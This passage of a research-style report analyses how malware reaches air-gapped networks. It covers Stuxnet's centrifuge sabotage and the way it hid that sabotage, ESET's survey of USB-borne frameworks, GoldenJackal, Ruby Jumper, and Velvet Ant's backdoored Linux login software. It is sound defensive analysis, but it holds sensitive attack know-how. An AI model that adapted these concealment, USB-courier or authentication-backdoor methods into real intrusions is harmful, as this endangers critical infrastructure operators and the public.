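Version 0.5 read the labels that engineers had given to valves and sensors in their project files. It looked for plant sections numbered A21 to A28, each with up to 18 cascades, which are groups of centrifuges joined by pipes. Each cascade had to contain 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with a specific maximum number in each stage. Public descriptions of Natanz mention sections A24, A26 and A28, and its cascades have the same arrangement of stages. This is the best technical evidence that Natanz was the target, and it is hard to see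 what other plant would match. Kaspersky nevertheless wrote in 2014 that the target was not known for certain and mentioned Fordow, another Iranian enrichment site, as a possibility.

The 2009 and 2010 versions checked for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from either Fararo Paya in Tehran or Vacon in Finland. They also checked that the converters were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second). A computer without this equipment could still spread the worm, so it infected many computers outside the plant it was built to attack.

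The two designs attacked different parts of the process. Version 0.5 waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. It then closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out, which raised the pressure. Later versions still contained this valve attack but never ran it.

Instead they changed the speed of the rotors, the spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges. After about 13 days of normal running, the worm raised the motors' frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it slowed them to 2 hertz and then brought them back to 1,064 hertz, which took 50 minutes. At one turn per cycle, 1,410 hertz is 84,600 turns a minute, about a third more than the normal 63,000 that Langner gives for this centrifuge. Slowing the rotors almost to a stop was also dangerous, because a rotor vibrates at certain speeds as it slows down and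 speeds up, and can break.

### How it hid the changes

Engineers who suspected a problem with a controller would normally read its program back and compare it with the original. Stuxnet defeated this check by replacing the part of the Siemens software that communicates with controllers. The replacement passed most requests through unchanged, but when an engineer asked to see an altered section, it returned a clean version, so the comparison showed nothing wrong. It also infected any new program that an engineer loaded.

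The worm also had to hide its effects from the operators. Version 0.5 recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while the valves were closed. Symantec's dossier says the speed attack also played back recorded frequencies to the monitoring software, but Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his analysis, the speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the speed values in its memory stopped changing, and any display that read them would have kept showing the last normal speed.

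Langner is probably right, since he wrote almost three years after the dossier and explains why the replay method could not work on the smaller controller. Either way, the operators would have seen a normal speed. But Langner points out that experienced staff could have heard the speed attack if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall, because it made at least 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again.

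### Contractors as the way in

Langner argues that the attackers could infect the computers of contractors who had permission to enter the plant, so they did not have to get past its defences themselves. The contractors' computers were probably less well protected than the plant's. In his account, a contractor would sooner or later unknowingly bring an infected laptop or USB drive on site and connect it to the most important systems, without any guard objecting.

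Langner also sees a change in access between the versions. Somebody had to install version 0.5 on a computer with the Siemens software or open an infected project there, which suggests that the attackers could get quite close to the right engineers. The 2009 version could spread through computers that had nothing to do with controllers, so he suspects that the attackers had lost their direct route. Alternatively, he says, other companies that the attackers could not reach directly may have installed the system that sets centrifuge speeds.

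Kaspersky's list, published a year later, supports him quite well. At least four of the five companies specialised in industrial automation, and the fifth may have been the centre of centrifuge development. The attackers infected Foolad Technic twice and Behpajooh three times, which would make little sense if they had chosen these companies at random.

But the list does not show that an employee of any of the five carried the worm into Natanz. Kaspersky suggests the attackers may have chosen these companies for their information, since Stuxnet collected data about Step 7 projects and companies like these would have plans of much of Iran's industry. Some of the infections may have been only for spying. Symantec left open whether the carrier was a contractor or somebody inside the organisation, and whether that person knew they were carrying the worm.

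If Langner is right, keeping the plant off the internet would not have stopped the worm, because contractors worked directly at the control cabinets. He considers air gaps worthwhile but insufficient, and he scorns experts who recommended them as the remedy for Stuxnet.

### The reported Dutch recruit

Nobody can tell from the code who made or delivered it. Researchers found a folder name, "myrtus", and a number that could be a date in 1979, and commentators connected both with Jewish history. Symantec warned against drawing conclusions from them, because attackers would naturally want to implicate somebody else. The claim that Stuxnet belonged to an American operation called Olympic Games comes largely from unnamed officials who spoke to David Sanger of the New York Times for a 2012 article. Public information about the person who brought the worm in also comes largely from unnamed sources.

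In 2019, press reports said the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer who helped get Stuxnet into Natanz, apparently on a USB stick. In January 2024, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant instead identified the recruit as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai. According to NL Times, the AIVD recruited him in 2005, and he was well placed because he already did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) reports that he installed equipment containing the malware at Natanz in 2007. De Volkskrant thought the equipment was probably a water pump.

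The year fits the forensic evidence, since version 0.5 was in circulation by November 2007. The 2024 account is also consistent with the infections at the five companies in 2009 and 2010. If a recruit delivered version 0.5 but was no longer available two years later, that would explain the loss of access Langner inferred from the code long before either report appeared. This is suggestive, but other explanations would fit just as well.

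The pump is harder to reconcile with the code. Version 0.5 ran on Windows computers and spread through project files opened in the Siemens software, and a water pump does not normally contain such a computer. The story could still be true if the pump came with a control unit and a project file for the plant's engineers, or if installing it let van Sabben connect a laptop or a drive. The summaries of the newspaper's account do not explain this step, and OODA Loop notes that the exact method remains unclear.

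Another reason for caution is that the 2024 report replaced both the Iranian recruit and the USB stick of the earlier account, as the Dutch trade publication Computable points out. Summaries of the report also disagree about when van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident in the United Arab Emirates. SystemTek (2024) says it was two weeks after the attack, while Computable says two years. It is also unclear whether he was an insider who knew what he was delivering or an unwitting carrier chosen by an intelligence service.

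The Dutch government was reportedly unaware of what he had done, and several members of parliament demanded an explanation. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the Dutch services are unlikely to have acted independently. That dispute concerns political responsibility and does not show how the worm got in. It is plausible that a recruited person was involved, and two press investigations agree on this, but the pump is the least certain part of the story.

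### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate of the number of centrifuges lost at Natanz is about 1,000. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had decommissioned and replaced about that many IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. IR-1s often failed, but the number replaced was higher than they expected, and the replacements came during a long period of poor performance. They concluded that Stuxnet could have been the cause.

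The June 2009 version could plausibly have caused the losses, since it had time to reach the plant and run through several cycles. The dates rule out the better-known versions of March and April 2010, which the developers compiled after most or all of the losses. The number of centrifuges lost is also close to 984, or six full cascades, and the speed attack could strike up to six cascades at once. But a plant might well replace whole cascades for other reasons.

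Langner is more doubtful. He writes that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause. McDonald and colleagues also cannot say whether version 0.5 did any damage, but they think the later change of method suggests that it did not fully achieve its aim. Outsiders therefore have no direct forensic proof that Stuxnet ran inside Natanz. The most likely explanation by far is still that it did, because the code matches the plant so exactly, the unusual losses came at the right time, and officials later claimed credit.

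Langner thinks the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and bewilder the engineers, because destroying hundreds at once would have exposed the sabotage. A low number of broken centrifuges would therefore not necessarily mean that the attack had failed. Iran was used to breakages, and in the summer of 2010 it had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, and that wrecking every running centrifuge at once would not have delayed it any longer.

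## Comparisons of malware built for isolated networks

Agent.btz and Stuxnet are the best-known malware to have reached isolated networks, but two cases are too few to show what attackers usually do. ESET (2021) compared all 17 air-gap frameworks known at the time, some built 15 years apart. All of them attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. At least 13 used malicious shortcut or autorun files, either to infect the first isolated computer or to spread from there to others.

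ESET attributes all 17 frameworks to advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled groups that usually work for a state or with its backing. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* connects some of the frameworks to groups in China and South Korea, and Fanny to the Equation Group, which is probably affiliated with the US National Security Agency. The Hacker News (2021) attributes USBStealer to the Russian group APT28. Well-funded groups from several countries all chose cheap USB drives, so the drives probably work well enough that few attackers need anything more exotic.

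### How ESET chose the 17

Air-gap malware had no agreed technical definition, and ESET's researchers debated the question before deciding to count malware that has an offline channel to the attacker. They relied on reports by more than ten organisations and did some analysis of their own to confirm details. ESET itself had discovered and analysed three of the 17 pieces of malware, according to Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz. Three others appear only in Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents, according to which they were in use between 2013 and 2016. ESET has never found a copy of any of them.

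ESET lists as a key finding that all the frameworks were "designed to perform some form of espionage", and concludes more strongly that they all shared the goal of spying on their target. Stuxnet fits the first statement because it collected some information, but it doesn't fit the second because its makers built it for sabotage. ESET evidently included Stuxnet, since Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz use its autorun file as an example in their slides, and the study mentions sabotage "at least in one case". In a later article about the group GoldenJackal, ESET wrote that the purpose of such attacks is always espionage, "perhaps with a side of sabotage", but espionage was the secondary purpose of Stuxnet.

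The definition also limits the finding, because it leaves out purely destructive malware. ESET's comparison is good evidence about how spies get data across an air gap, but it can't show how common sabotage is.

### The courier cycle

Most of the 17 frameworks let attackers work entirely remotely. ESET calls them connected frameworks because part of the malware runs on a computer with internet access and part on the isolated computer, while someone unknowingly carries a drive between the two. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the study, gave Dark Reading the example of an administrator who downloads a software installer on an infected computer, copies it to a drive and installs it on one isolated machine after another.

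The complete cycle has six stages, and each can fail.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | The attackers infect a connected computer, for example through an email attachment | Its users never carry drives to the isolated network, or antivirus software removes the malware |
| Loading | The malware detects a drive and copies itself to it | The site disables USB ports or keeps drives that never touch ordinary computers |
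| Entry | Somebody plugs the drive into an isolated computer, and the code runs | Staff clean the drive first, an update has closed the flaw, or nobody clicks on the disguised file |
| Collection | The code finds files and writes them to the drive | That computer holds nothing useful, or the drive does not accept new data |
| Return | Somebody plugs the drive into an infected connected computer | The drive stays inside or goes to a clean computer, or technicians have found the malware in the meantime |
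| New orders | The drive carries commands back to the isolated computer | Any of the problems with loading and entry |

Frameworks that only send data out skip the last stage.

Patient attackers can make up for much of the fragility of a long chain like this by trying repeatedly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the first five stages works 80 per cent of the time. A single cycle would then succeed only about a third of the time, but over ten cycles the attackers would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. The calculation assumes that failures happen by chance, such as when a user in a hurry doesn't open the folder. If a site has physically removed its USB ports, the tenth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. A control that always stops one stage therefore protects much better against a patient attacker than several that usually work.

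ESET advises organisations to keep email off the connected computers, remove or disable USB ports, clean every drive before it enters the isolated network and stop computers from running programs stored on drives. For organisations that cannot do without USB ports, it suggests leaving them only on systems that absolutely need them.

Some malware also hid data in transit. One framework that Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz describe created an invalid entry in the drive's file directory and used the space behind it to store its modules, commands and stolen data. Another appended data to Word documents. Someone looking through the files on such a drive would probably not notice anything wrong.

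### Frameworks that need someone on site

The rarer offline frameworks involve no internet-connected computer. ESET concludes that these attacks need an operator or collaborator on the ground, who prepares the drive, runs the malware on the isolated computer and takes the data away. The Hacker News lists ProjectSauron, Brutal Kangaroo and EZCheese as examples. Brutal Kangaroo is a CIA tool known from the Vault 7 documents. Schneier reports in *Entries Tagged "airgaps"* that ProjectSauron had been active since at least 2011 and had about 30 targets.

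Dorais-Joncas calls the simplest version "the James Bond scenario". Someone with access plugs in a drive, the malware copies the files it is looking for, and the person leaves with the drive. ESET found that malware for this purpose doesn't try to survive a restart, which it doesn't need to do. USB Thief, another of the 17, runs from the drive and leaves no evidence on the computer, according to Trend Micro's *USB Thief Malware Targets Air-gapped Systems*.

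An accomplice on site removes most of the uncertainty from the courier cycle, because nobody has to be tricked and the drive is certain to come back. But the attackers have to recruit or place the accomplice, who risks arrest each time. Cleaning procedures for drives help less, since an accomplice can skip them, but disabled USB ports and searches at the door still work.

Some attacks combine the two methods. The slides by Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz show malware on a connected computer that infects a drive only if it contains a particular marker. Somebody then deliberately runs the program on the isolated side. This helper needs no technical skill and never has to meet the attackers to receive new software.

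### GoldenJackal's two tool sets

Since the 2021 study, the most detailed new evidence has come from ESET's work on GoldenJackal. ESET found the group's older tool set in 2019 at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus. Its main component, GoldenDealer, is meant to run on both sides of the gap. It checks for an internet connection every 15 minutes to determine which side it is on. It also marks the drives it encounters to recognise those that have been in both a connected and an isolated computer.

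According to ESET's reconstruction, the first infection depends on a user clicking on a fake folder. GoldenDealer then writes a description of the isolated computer to a hidden file on the drive. When the drive returns to the connected computer, GoldenDealer sends this description to the attackers' server, which sends back programs to run on the isolated machine. When the drive is next plugged into that machine, GoldenDealer runs them without anyone having to click, because it is already active there. If one of those programs collects documents, the drive has to return to the connected computer before the attackers can read them, so they need at least two round trips to get their first document.

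ESET did not observe these steps on an isolated computer. It saw GoldenDealer start a backdoor on a computer with internet access, and it saw another tool on a connected computer collect files from drives and send them out. It never found the worm that would have loaded the drive, or the component that would have copied documents from the isolated computer onto the drive. ESET assumes that both existed, partly because the group used a similar worm elsewhere. This is reasonable, since GoldenDealer would make little sense without them. The attackers had also built the collecting tool exclusively for this victim. The evidence shows that the group deployed a tool for crossing the gap, but the crossing itself is still an inference.

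The newer tool set is weaker evidence that an air gap was crossed. ESET observed it at a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. One of the tools, GoldenAce, spreads other programs on USB drives and collects the files they leave there. ESET writes that GoldenAce could be used against isolated systems but, unlike GoldenDealer, is "not specifically built for that". ESET also did not obtain the program that GoldenAce delivered. The headline of Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* therefore goes further than the findings, although the article describes the tools only as capable of targeting such systems.

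Two other tools in the newer set run on an infected computer and copy interesting files from any USB drive plugged into it. One looks for file names containing words such as "pass", "login" or "key". These tools can obtain documents from an isolated network without any malware getting into it. If an employee copies a report from an isolated computer to a drive and then opens it on an infected office computer, the attackers get the report. Cleaning drives before they enter the isolated network would not prevent this.

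ESET does not know how GoldenJackal first got into either organisation, and it has not linked the group to any government. A phrase in the code suggests that the developers may speak Russian, but ESET considers this weak evidence.

### SnakeDisk and Ruby Jumper

In August 2025 IBM researchers found a USB worm that they named SnakeDisk. They attributed it to Mustang Panda, the group behind PlugX, one of ESET's 17 frameworks. Mühr and Chung's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes how the worm moves the owner's files into a hidden folder and leaves a program with the same name as the drive. A user who clicks on the program to open the drive starts the infection. SnakeDisk checks the computer's internet address and is supposed to run only in Thailand.

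The researchers suggest that the group "may be seeking to penetrate air-gap systems", which are common in government networks. The worm's restriction to Thailand shows an interest in that country but is not evidence that it targets isolated networks. SnakeDisk does carry on if its location check fails because of a network error, so it could run on a computer with no internet access, which fits the researchers' suggestion. However, it installs a backdoor that needs an internet connection to receive commands from its server, so the backdoor would be cut off on an isolated computer. The analysed copy lacks the offline channel it would need to meet ESET's definition. It came from VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and the researchers did not recover its configuration file or identify a victim. SnakeDisk could probably get into an isolated network and run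 there, but there is no sign that it ever did or that it could bring data back out.

In Ruby Jumper, the APT37 campaign that Zscaler reported in February 2026, malware carries commands into isolated networks and stolen data out. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) shows that the attackers divided the work between two programs. VIRUSTASK puts the look-alike shortcuts on any drive with at least two gigabytes free. THUMBSBD carries the commands and stolen data in a hidden folder that imitates the Windows recycle bin. A command can include an identifier for a particular computer, so that other machines in the isolated network ignore it. The commands can list folders, steal files or run any instruction the attackers choose, which is much more than most of the older frameworks could do.

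The campaign also installed two surveillance programs, one of which records keystrokes, sound and video. Both need an internet connection to communicate, so on an isolated computer the attackers would have to rely on THUMBSBD. The file that VIRUSTASK needs to infect a new computer was empty when first installed. Park thinks the attackers filled it later, by hand or with a command. They may have wanted to choose which drives became infectious, which would also keep the malware from spreading as widely as Stuxnet did.

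Park does not name any isolated network that APT37 reached. The only clue to the intended victims is a decoy document, an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It suggests a reader interested in North Korean views. Ruby Jumper therefore demonstrates a capability, but as with SnakeDisk, no crossing of an air gap was observed.

The espionage group Tropic Trooper used USBferry, one of the older frameworks. Trend Micro reports that it observed the group move from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. According to the company, the group knew that armed forces may check USB drives on a quarantined machine before allowing their use, so it looked for related organisations with weaker security. Langner described the same approach in Stuxnet, where he thought contractors were the weak point.

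Evidence of data coming back out is even harder to find. Ramsay, another of the 17, gathers Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder and can add copies of itself to programs on removable drives. But in an account that Schneier reproduces, ESET says it could not find the part of Ramsay that sends data out or work out how the operators retrieved the files. ESET was missing the same evidence at the embassy in Belarus. The missing parts would run or leave traces mostly on isolated machines, which security companies can rarely examine.

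### What happened after Microsoft restricted autorun

Since so many frameworks relied on autorun, Microsoft's decision to restrict it is a useful test of how much one control can achieve. Windows 7, released in 2009, no longer ran programs automatically from USB drives. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) cites the spread of the Conficker worm and similar malware as the reason. Microsoft offered the same change for Windows XP and Vista that year, but users had to find and install it themselves. Panda Security, an antivirus company, called this optional update effectively useless for protecting XP users. XP was still the most widely used version of Windows. In February 2011 Microsoft added the change to its regular updates, at first as an option and later automatically, according to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011).

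Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May, after the Autorun update, infections per scanned computer had fallen by 59 per cent on XP and 74 per cent on Vista compared with 2010. The Register (2011) reports 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the update than in the three months before. The 82 per cent in Computerworld's headline applies only to the most recent edition of Vista (Rashid, *Autorun Malware Declined Since Update*, 2011).

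This was a before-and-after comparison, so other causes could have contributed. Still, the timing fits, and so does an earlier comparison. eWEEK's *Microsoft Windows Update Targets AutoRun Worms* reports that XP users had been nearly ten times as likely as Windows 7 users to catch one of these worms. The infections did not stop completely, partly because many of the worms could also spread in other ways.

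The benefit to isolated networks was less certain. Microsoft's counts come from computers that report to it over the internet, so they leave out isolated ones, which had to wait for somebody to bring in the update. The change also did not apply to CDs and DVDs, so it did not protect sites that used discs instead of USB drives.

Determined attackers already had an alternative to autorun. Stuxnet switched to the shortcut flaw, which worked even on computers with autorun switched off, about a year before the autorun update reached most XP users. Dorais-Joncas told Dark Reading that many of the 17 frameworks also used flaws Microsoft had already fixed. Prompt updates would have forced their makers to find a zero-day or use a less efficient method.

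The later tools use a less efficient method. JackalWorm (the GoldenJackal worm with the fake folder), SnakeDisk and VIRUSTASK all need somebody to click on what looks like a familiar folder, drive or document, whereas with autorun, plugging in the drive was enough. Microsoft's restriction of autorun and later fixes have probably made each attempt less likely to succeed, but for a group that can keep trying, a failed attempt is mostly a delay.

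### What antivirus companies do not see

Security companies found most of these frameworks, but they see little of what happens behind air gaps, so the sample is uneven in ways that affect nearly every result.

Connected frameworks are much easier to find than offline ones. Their first stage runs on an ordinary computer with internet access, where antivirus software can detect and report it. An offline attack involves only the drive and the isolated computer. USB Thief was designed to leave nothing on the computer, so an investigator would generally need the drive. ESET calls offline frameworks rarer, but they may just be harder to find.

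The dates are also hard to interpret, because frameworks often come to light years after their first use. SecurityWeek takes the appearance of four new frameworks in 2020 as proof that attackers had become more interested in isolated systems, but it could equally mean that researchers had become better at finding them.

The Vault 7 documents allow a rough check on how much malware security companies miss, because they revealed three frameworks independently of antivirus software. ESET, which searched its own files and the published work of other companies, knew of no copy of any of the three. If security companies found 80 per cent of all such malware, the chance of their missing all three would be less than one in a hundred. If they found half, it would be one in eight. The sample is very small and comes from a single agency, which may hide its tools better than most. The three may also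 be related, so a company that missed one would probably miss the others. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that the 17 are close to a complete list.

Every framework studied attacked Windows, probably partly because engineers and officials mostly use Windows computers. The finding also reflects where antivirus companies have most of their customers. Malware for the specialised systems inside an isolated plant could go unnoticed for longer.

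Dorais-Joncas told Dark Reading that USB drives are "the one and only point of entry ever observed into air-gapped networks". That may be accurate for the malware his team studied, but studying malware could hardly have revealed some alternatives. An insider who copies files to a disc uses no malware. A radio implant hidden in a cable or circuit board leaves no suspicious file for an antivirus program to scan. Such devices are known from leaked documents.

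ESET found no framework that sent data by sound, heat or stray radio waves. This finding is more informative, because such malware would have to contain code for doing so, and researchers who took it apart would have a good chance of recognising that code. ESET mentions alleged sightings of such attacks but says that nobody has published a case that other researchers could review.

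## Inspections and investigations that looked for hidden connections

Attackers infect USB drives to reach isolated computers because they have no easier way in. If a network that its owner calls isolated still has a working link to the office, attackers can use that link instead. Such break-ins can make air gaps look unreliable even though the site never had one, so it matters how often owners wrongly call their networks isolated.

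### Operation Highland

On 8 June 2026 the security firm Sygnia published its Operation Highland investigation of a break-in by the Chinese group Velvet Ant to a network segment without internet access. Sygnia did not disclose the victim's name or industry, according to Clubic's French account, *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau*.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* that the intruders first took control of internet-facing servers. They installed an altered version of a public networking tool and a program for relaying traffic, disguised both as ordinary system processes, and set both to start whenever a server restarted.

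The attackers then changed the settings of a public web server so that it passed certain requests to an internal server. Each of these requests started a small program there named "uptime", after a standard Linux command. The program logged in to a machine in the segment and ran a script on it. This let the attackers run code in the segment and obtain sensitive data from it, while anyone watching from outside would see only requests to a website.

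In the last stage, the intruders replaced the software that checks logins on the Linux computers they had compromised. Some of the altered copies accepted a secret password, and others also recorded the usernames and passwords of everyone who logged in. The altered remote-login programs recorded every command people typed. The intruders also added their own digital keys to the servers' lists of accepted keys, which gave them another way back in.

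Sygnia does not explain how the group first got into the public servers, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*. The group may have used a software flaw, a stolen password or help from an employee.

Investigators found the earliest traces, which date from 2016, using password and command logs left by an older version of the altered programs. These logs are good evidence that the group was active in the organisation's network that year, but they can't show that it stayed there continuously. Chen Tiktin, who leads an incident response team at Sygnia, mentions a keystroke log going back "over five years". Clubic reports that the intruders falsified the dates on their log files. Even five years would be about 15 times the median stay that Mandiant reported for espionage intruders.

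### Why Highland was not an air gap breach

The chain depended on one internal server that could open a login session on a machine in the segment, so the segment was only logically isolated. Administrators presumably needed this connection for their work. A true air gap would have stopped every request at the internal server. A data diode that only let data out of the segment would also have stopped the requests, because a remote login needs traffic in both directions.

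Tiktin accurately described the target as "a network the attacker had no direct path into", but some retellings overstated its isolation. Clubic calls the network air-gapped. iThome's Taiwanese report *中國駭客組織Velvet Ant滲透關鍵基礎設施，潛伏隔離網路環境近十年* calls it completely isolated from the internet, but also describes the chain of servers that led into it. Anyone counting air gap failures from press coverage would probably include this case by mistake.

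Sygnia reported a similar campaign in July 2025 by a group it calls Fire Ant, which is also linked to China. Sygnia said the group attacked the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine, and reached restricted parts of networks that the victims had considered isolated. An attacker who controls that software may not need to get past the barriers between the virtual computers, since they share the same hardware.

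Outsiders can't check either case because Sygnia, which sells incident response, doesn't name the victims. But its technical account of Highland is detailed and plausible, and it had little reason to exaggerate how well connected the network was, since "no direct path" is a less dramatic claim than a broken air gap.

### Why it went unnoticed and was hard to undo

Security software mostly looks for known malicious programs or unusual behaviour. The intruders in Highland changed programs found on nearly every Linux computer, which kept working normally for legitimate users. A hidden switch turned off the recording when the intruders logged in. Help Net Security quotes Sygnia as saying that their presence was "by design, indistinguishable from legitimate administrative activity".

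The isolation may have made discovery less likely. Sygnia warns that assuming a network is isolated can create a false sense of security. The defenders could have found the altered programs by comparing them with clean copies, but people seldom check login software this way, especially on machines they believe no outsider can reach.

In two cases from 2024, Velvet Ant turned devices that distribute network traffic into internal command servers and planted a backdoor on Cisco network switches. The Hacker News (2026) reports that each time defenders find one of the group's footholds, it moves to equipment they watch less closely.

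The defenders had to replace the altered login software before changing passwords, because it would have recorded the new ones for the intruders. A wrong or incompatible copy could have locked the administrators out of a computer running critical infrastructure. The servers used several versions of Linux, and each version needed its own replacement. Most computers in the segment had no internet access, so they could not download clean copies. Sygnia built a laboratory to test each replacement, examined every machine beforehand and prepared ways to reverse the changes if something failed.

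The lack of internet access therefore slowed the clean-up more than it had slowed the intruders. A true air gap would create the same difficulty for defenders, which is a reason to keep verified copies of essential software on the isolated side.

### The 2011 inspection figures

Highland is a single case, discovered because of a break-in. Inspections are better evidence of how common hidden connections are, because inspectors also visit sites with no known attacks.

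The best-known inspection figures come from Sean McGurk, who directed a cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security. He told a congressional hearing on 25 May 2011 that, in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found the network that runs the machinery separated from the company's business network. The two had 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in some extreme cases (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Cybersecurity*, hearing transcript, 2011).

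Having many connections is risky because an intruder needs only one that is badly configured. As an illustration, if each connection independently had a one in twenty chance of containing a usable mistake, a site with 11 connections would have a 43 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a site with 250 would almost certainly contain one.

McGurk did not tell the committee how his department chose the sites. If it had picked 300 companies at random and found no separation at any of them, the true share of separated networks would very probably be below 1 per cent. But companies that had cut off their control systems may have seen less reason to invite inspectors. McGurk also didn't say how many of the owners had claimed that their networks were isolated, so we can't tell from his figures how often such a claim is false.

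The figures don't cover military or classified networks. They also describe links to the business network, not direct exposure to the internet. An outsider would usually have to break into the office computers first, as Velvet Ant broke into servers before reaching its target.

McGurk did not dismiss isolation, although people often cite his figures as an argument against relying on it. He told the committee that many control systems were 10 to 30 years old and could not run modern security software. He said their owners had to place them in a secure enclave or otherwise reduce the risk of operating them in a connected world.

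In April 2026, the security firm Censys scanned the internet and found more than 5,200 Rockwell Automation industrial controllers that anyone could reach, about three-quarters of them in the United States, according to Jacobs in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*. Such a scan detects only equipment that answers requests from the open internet, so it misses controllers that an intruder could reach only through the office network, which is the kind of connection McGurk's teams counted. It also doesn't show whether owners knew about the exposure. The Censys figure therefore shows that many controllers have no isolation at all, but updating McGurk's finding would require inspections inside the plants.

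### The argument that industrial air gaps are a myth

Eric Byres, a control-systems engineer, made the best-known case against industrial air gaps. In *The Air Gap* (2013), he called them an enduring myth and cited McGurk's figures as evidence. He also checked the main control-equipment manufacturers' manuals and found no air gaps in their recommended designs. Siemens had advised customers in 2011 to consider an air gap but removed the advice a few months later.

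Byres mainly argued that a modern plant needs software fixes, control programs, new production recipes and help from equipment suppliers, and that if managers cut the network cable, all of this will come in on laptops and USB drives. He thought these routes were just as easy to infect as a network connection and harder to manage. He accepted that very high-risk systems, such as reactor controls, might really have air gaps.

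Byres replied in *SCADA Air Gaps* to some readers who thought he rejected separation technology altogether. He said that he valued firewalls and data diodes, and that he was attacking the belief that anyone can truly isolate a control system from the outside world. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "air gap" means. A plant that receives all its files by hand has an air gap under Shirey's definition, but Byres would not call it isolated. Such plants may exist, but his argument is a good reason not to assume that they are safe.

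*Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), a reply to an earlier post by Byres, accepted that most plants could no longer afford full separation. In the 1990s, companies had connected their machinery to business software to see stocks, quality and equipment use in real time, which typically cut costs at a large site by 3 to 8 per cent. Most plants could run safely for a long time without that connection, but few could do so profitably.

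The author nevertheless wrote that the water industry still used air gaps routinely and that many industries used them to isolate safety systems. This could be compatible with McGurk's figures, because a plant may connect its main control network to the office network and isolate only its safety equipment. An assessment of the main network would then count the plant as connected. However, the article is not a reliable guide to how common air gaps were, because it gives no numbers and describes their use in sensitive control systems as occasional in one paragraph and routine in the next.

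For most other plants, the author recommended one-way gateways, a form of data diode. These copy readings to a second database on the office network for staff to consult. The author conceded that the gateways do not stop insiders or infected software updates, and are unsuitable where a computer must send commands to machinery every few seconds.

Both sides had commercial interests. Byres worked for a company that sold industrial firewalls, and his critic had just joined Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells one-way gateways. Still, neither thought complete separation was practical for most factories, and both expected files to keep coming in from outside. They disagreed mainly about whether removing the network route is worth the trouble if the other routes remain.

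For a site that expects a determined attacker, it probably is. The group in the Highland case had a live connection, so it could give orders at any time without waiting for anyone to carry a drive, and it kept its access for years.

### Forgotten connections at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants seem the most likely places to have real air gaps. According to *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback*, nuclear security rules of the time offered two choices for the most sensitive control networks, an air gap or a one-way link that only lets data out.

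For *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities*, a 2015 report for the London think tank Chatham House, Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone interviewed about 30 people who worked in or with the nuclear industry in several countries. They concluded that it is a myth that all nuclear facilities are air-gapped. Some facilities had virtual private networks (encrypted connections that let people work on a system from elsewhere), and the operators did not always know about them.

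Thirty interviews can establish that such connections existed, but not how common they were. The researchers did not inspect the plants, and their interviewees may have been more likely to remember the worst examples. The researchers did find that operators could be unaware of a connection, so even a sincere assurance from an operator is not enough to establish that a plant has no such connection.

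In January 2003, the Slammer worm exposed a hidden connection at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The worm spread across the internet by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The plant's firewall would have blocked it, but a contractor had a data line into the company's business network that bypassed the firewall. The worm came in through that line and then spread to the plant's own network. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months earlier, but nobody at the plant had installed it.

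The worm's traffic overloaded the network. For nearly five hours, operators could not use a display that shows safety readings such as core temperature, and another monitoring computer was unavailable for about six hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and older analogue instruments kept working, so there was no immediate danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the incident in a notice to other plants that August.

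Davis-Besse was logically isolated except for a contractor's unguarded line, which let in the Slammer worm. Nobody had aimed Slammer at the plant, but a determined intruder could have looked for that contractor deliberately, much as Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers looked for contractors who worked at Natanz.

### Intrusions that seem to have stopped at the office network

At the Kudankulam nuclear plant in India, separation may have kept an intruder away from the reactor controls. In October 2019, reports spread that malware had infected the plant. A plant official at first denied them, saying that the control system could not be attacked because it stood alone. A day later the operator, the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India, confirmed malware on one computer. It said the computer belonged to an administrative network that had internet access but was isolated from the critical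 internal network.

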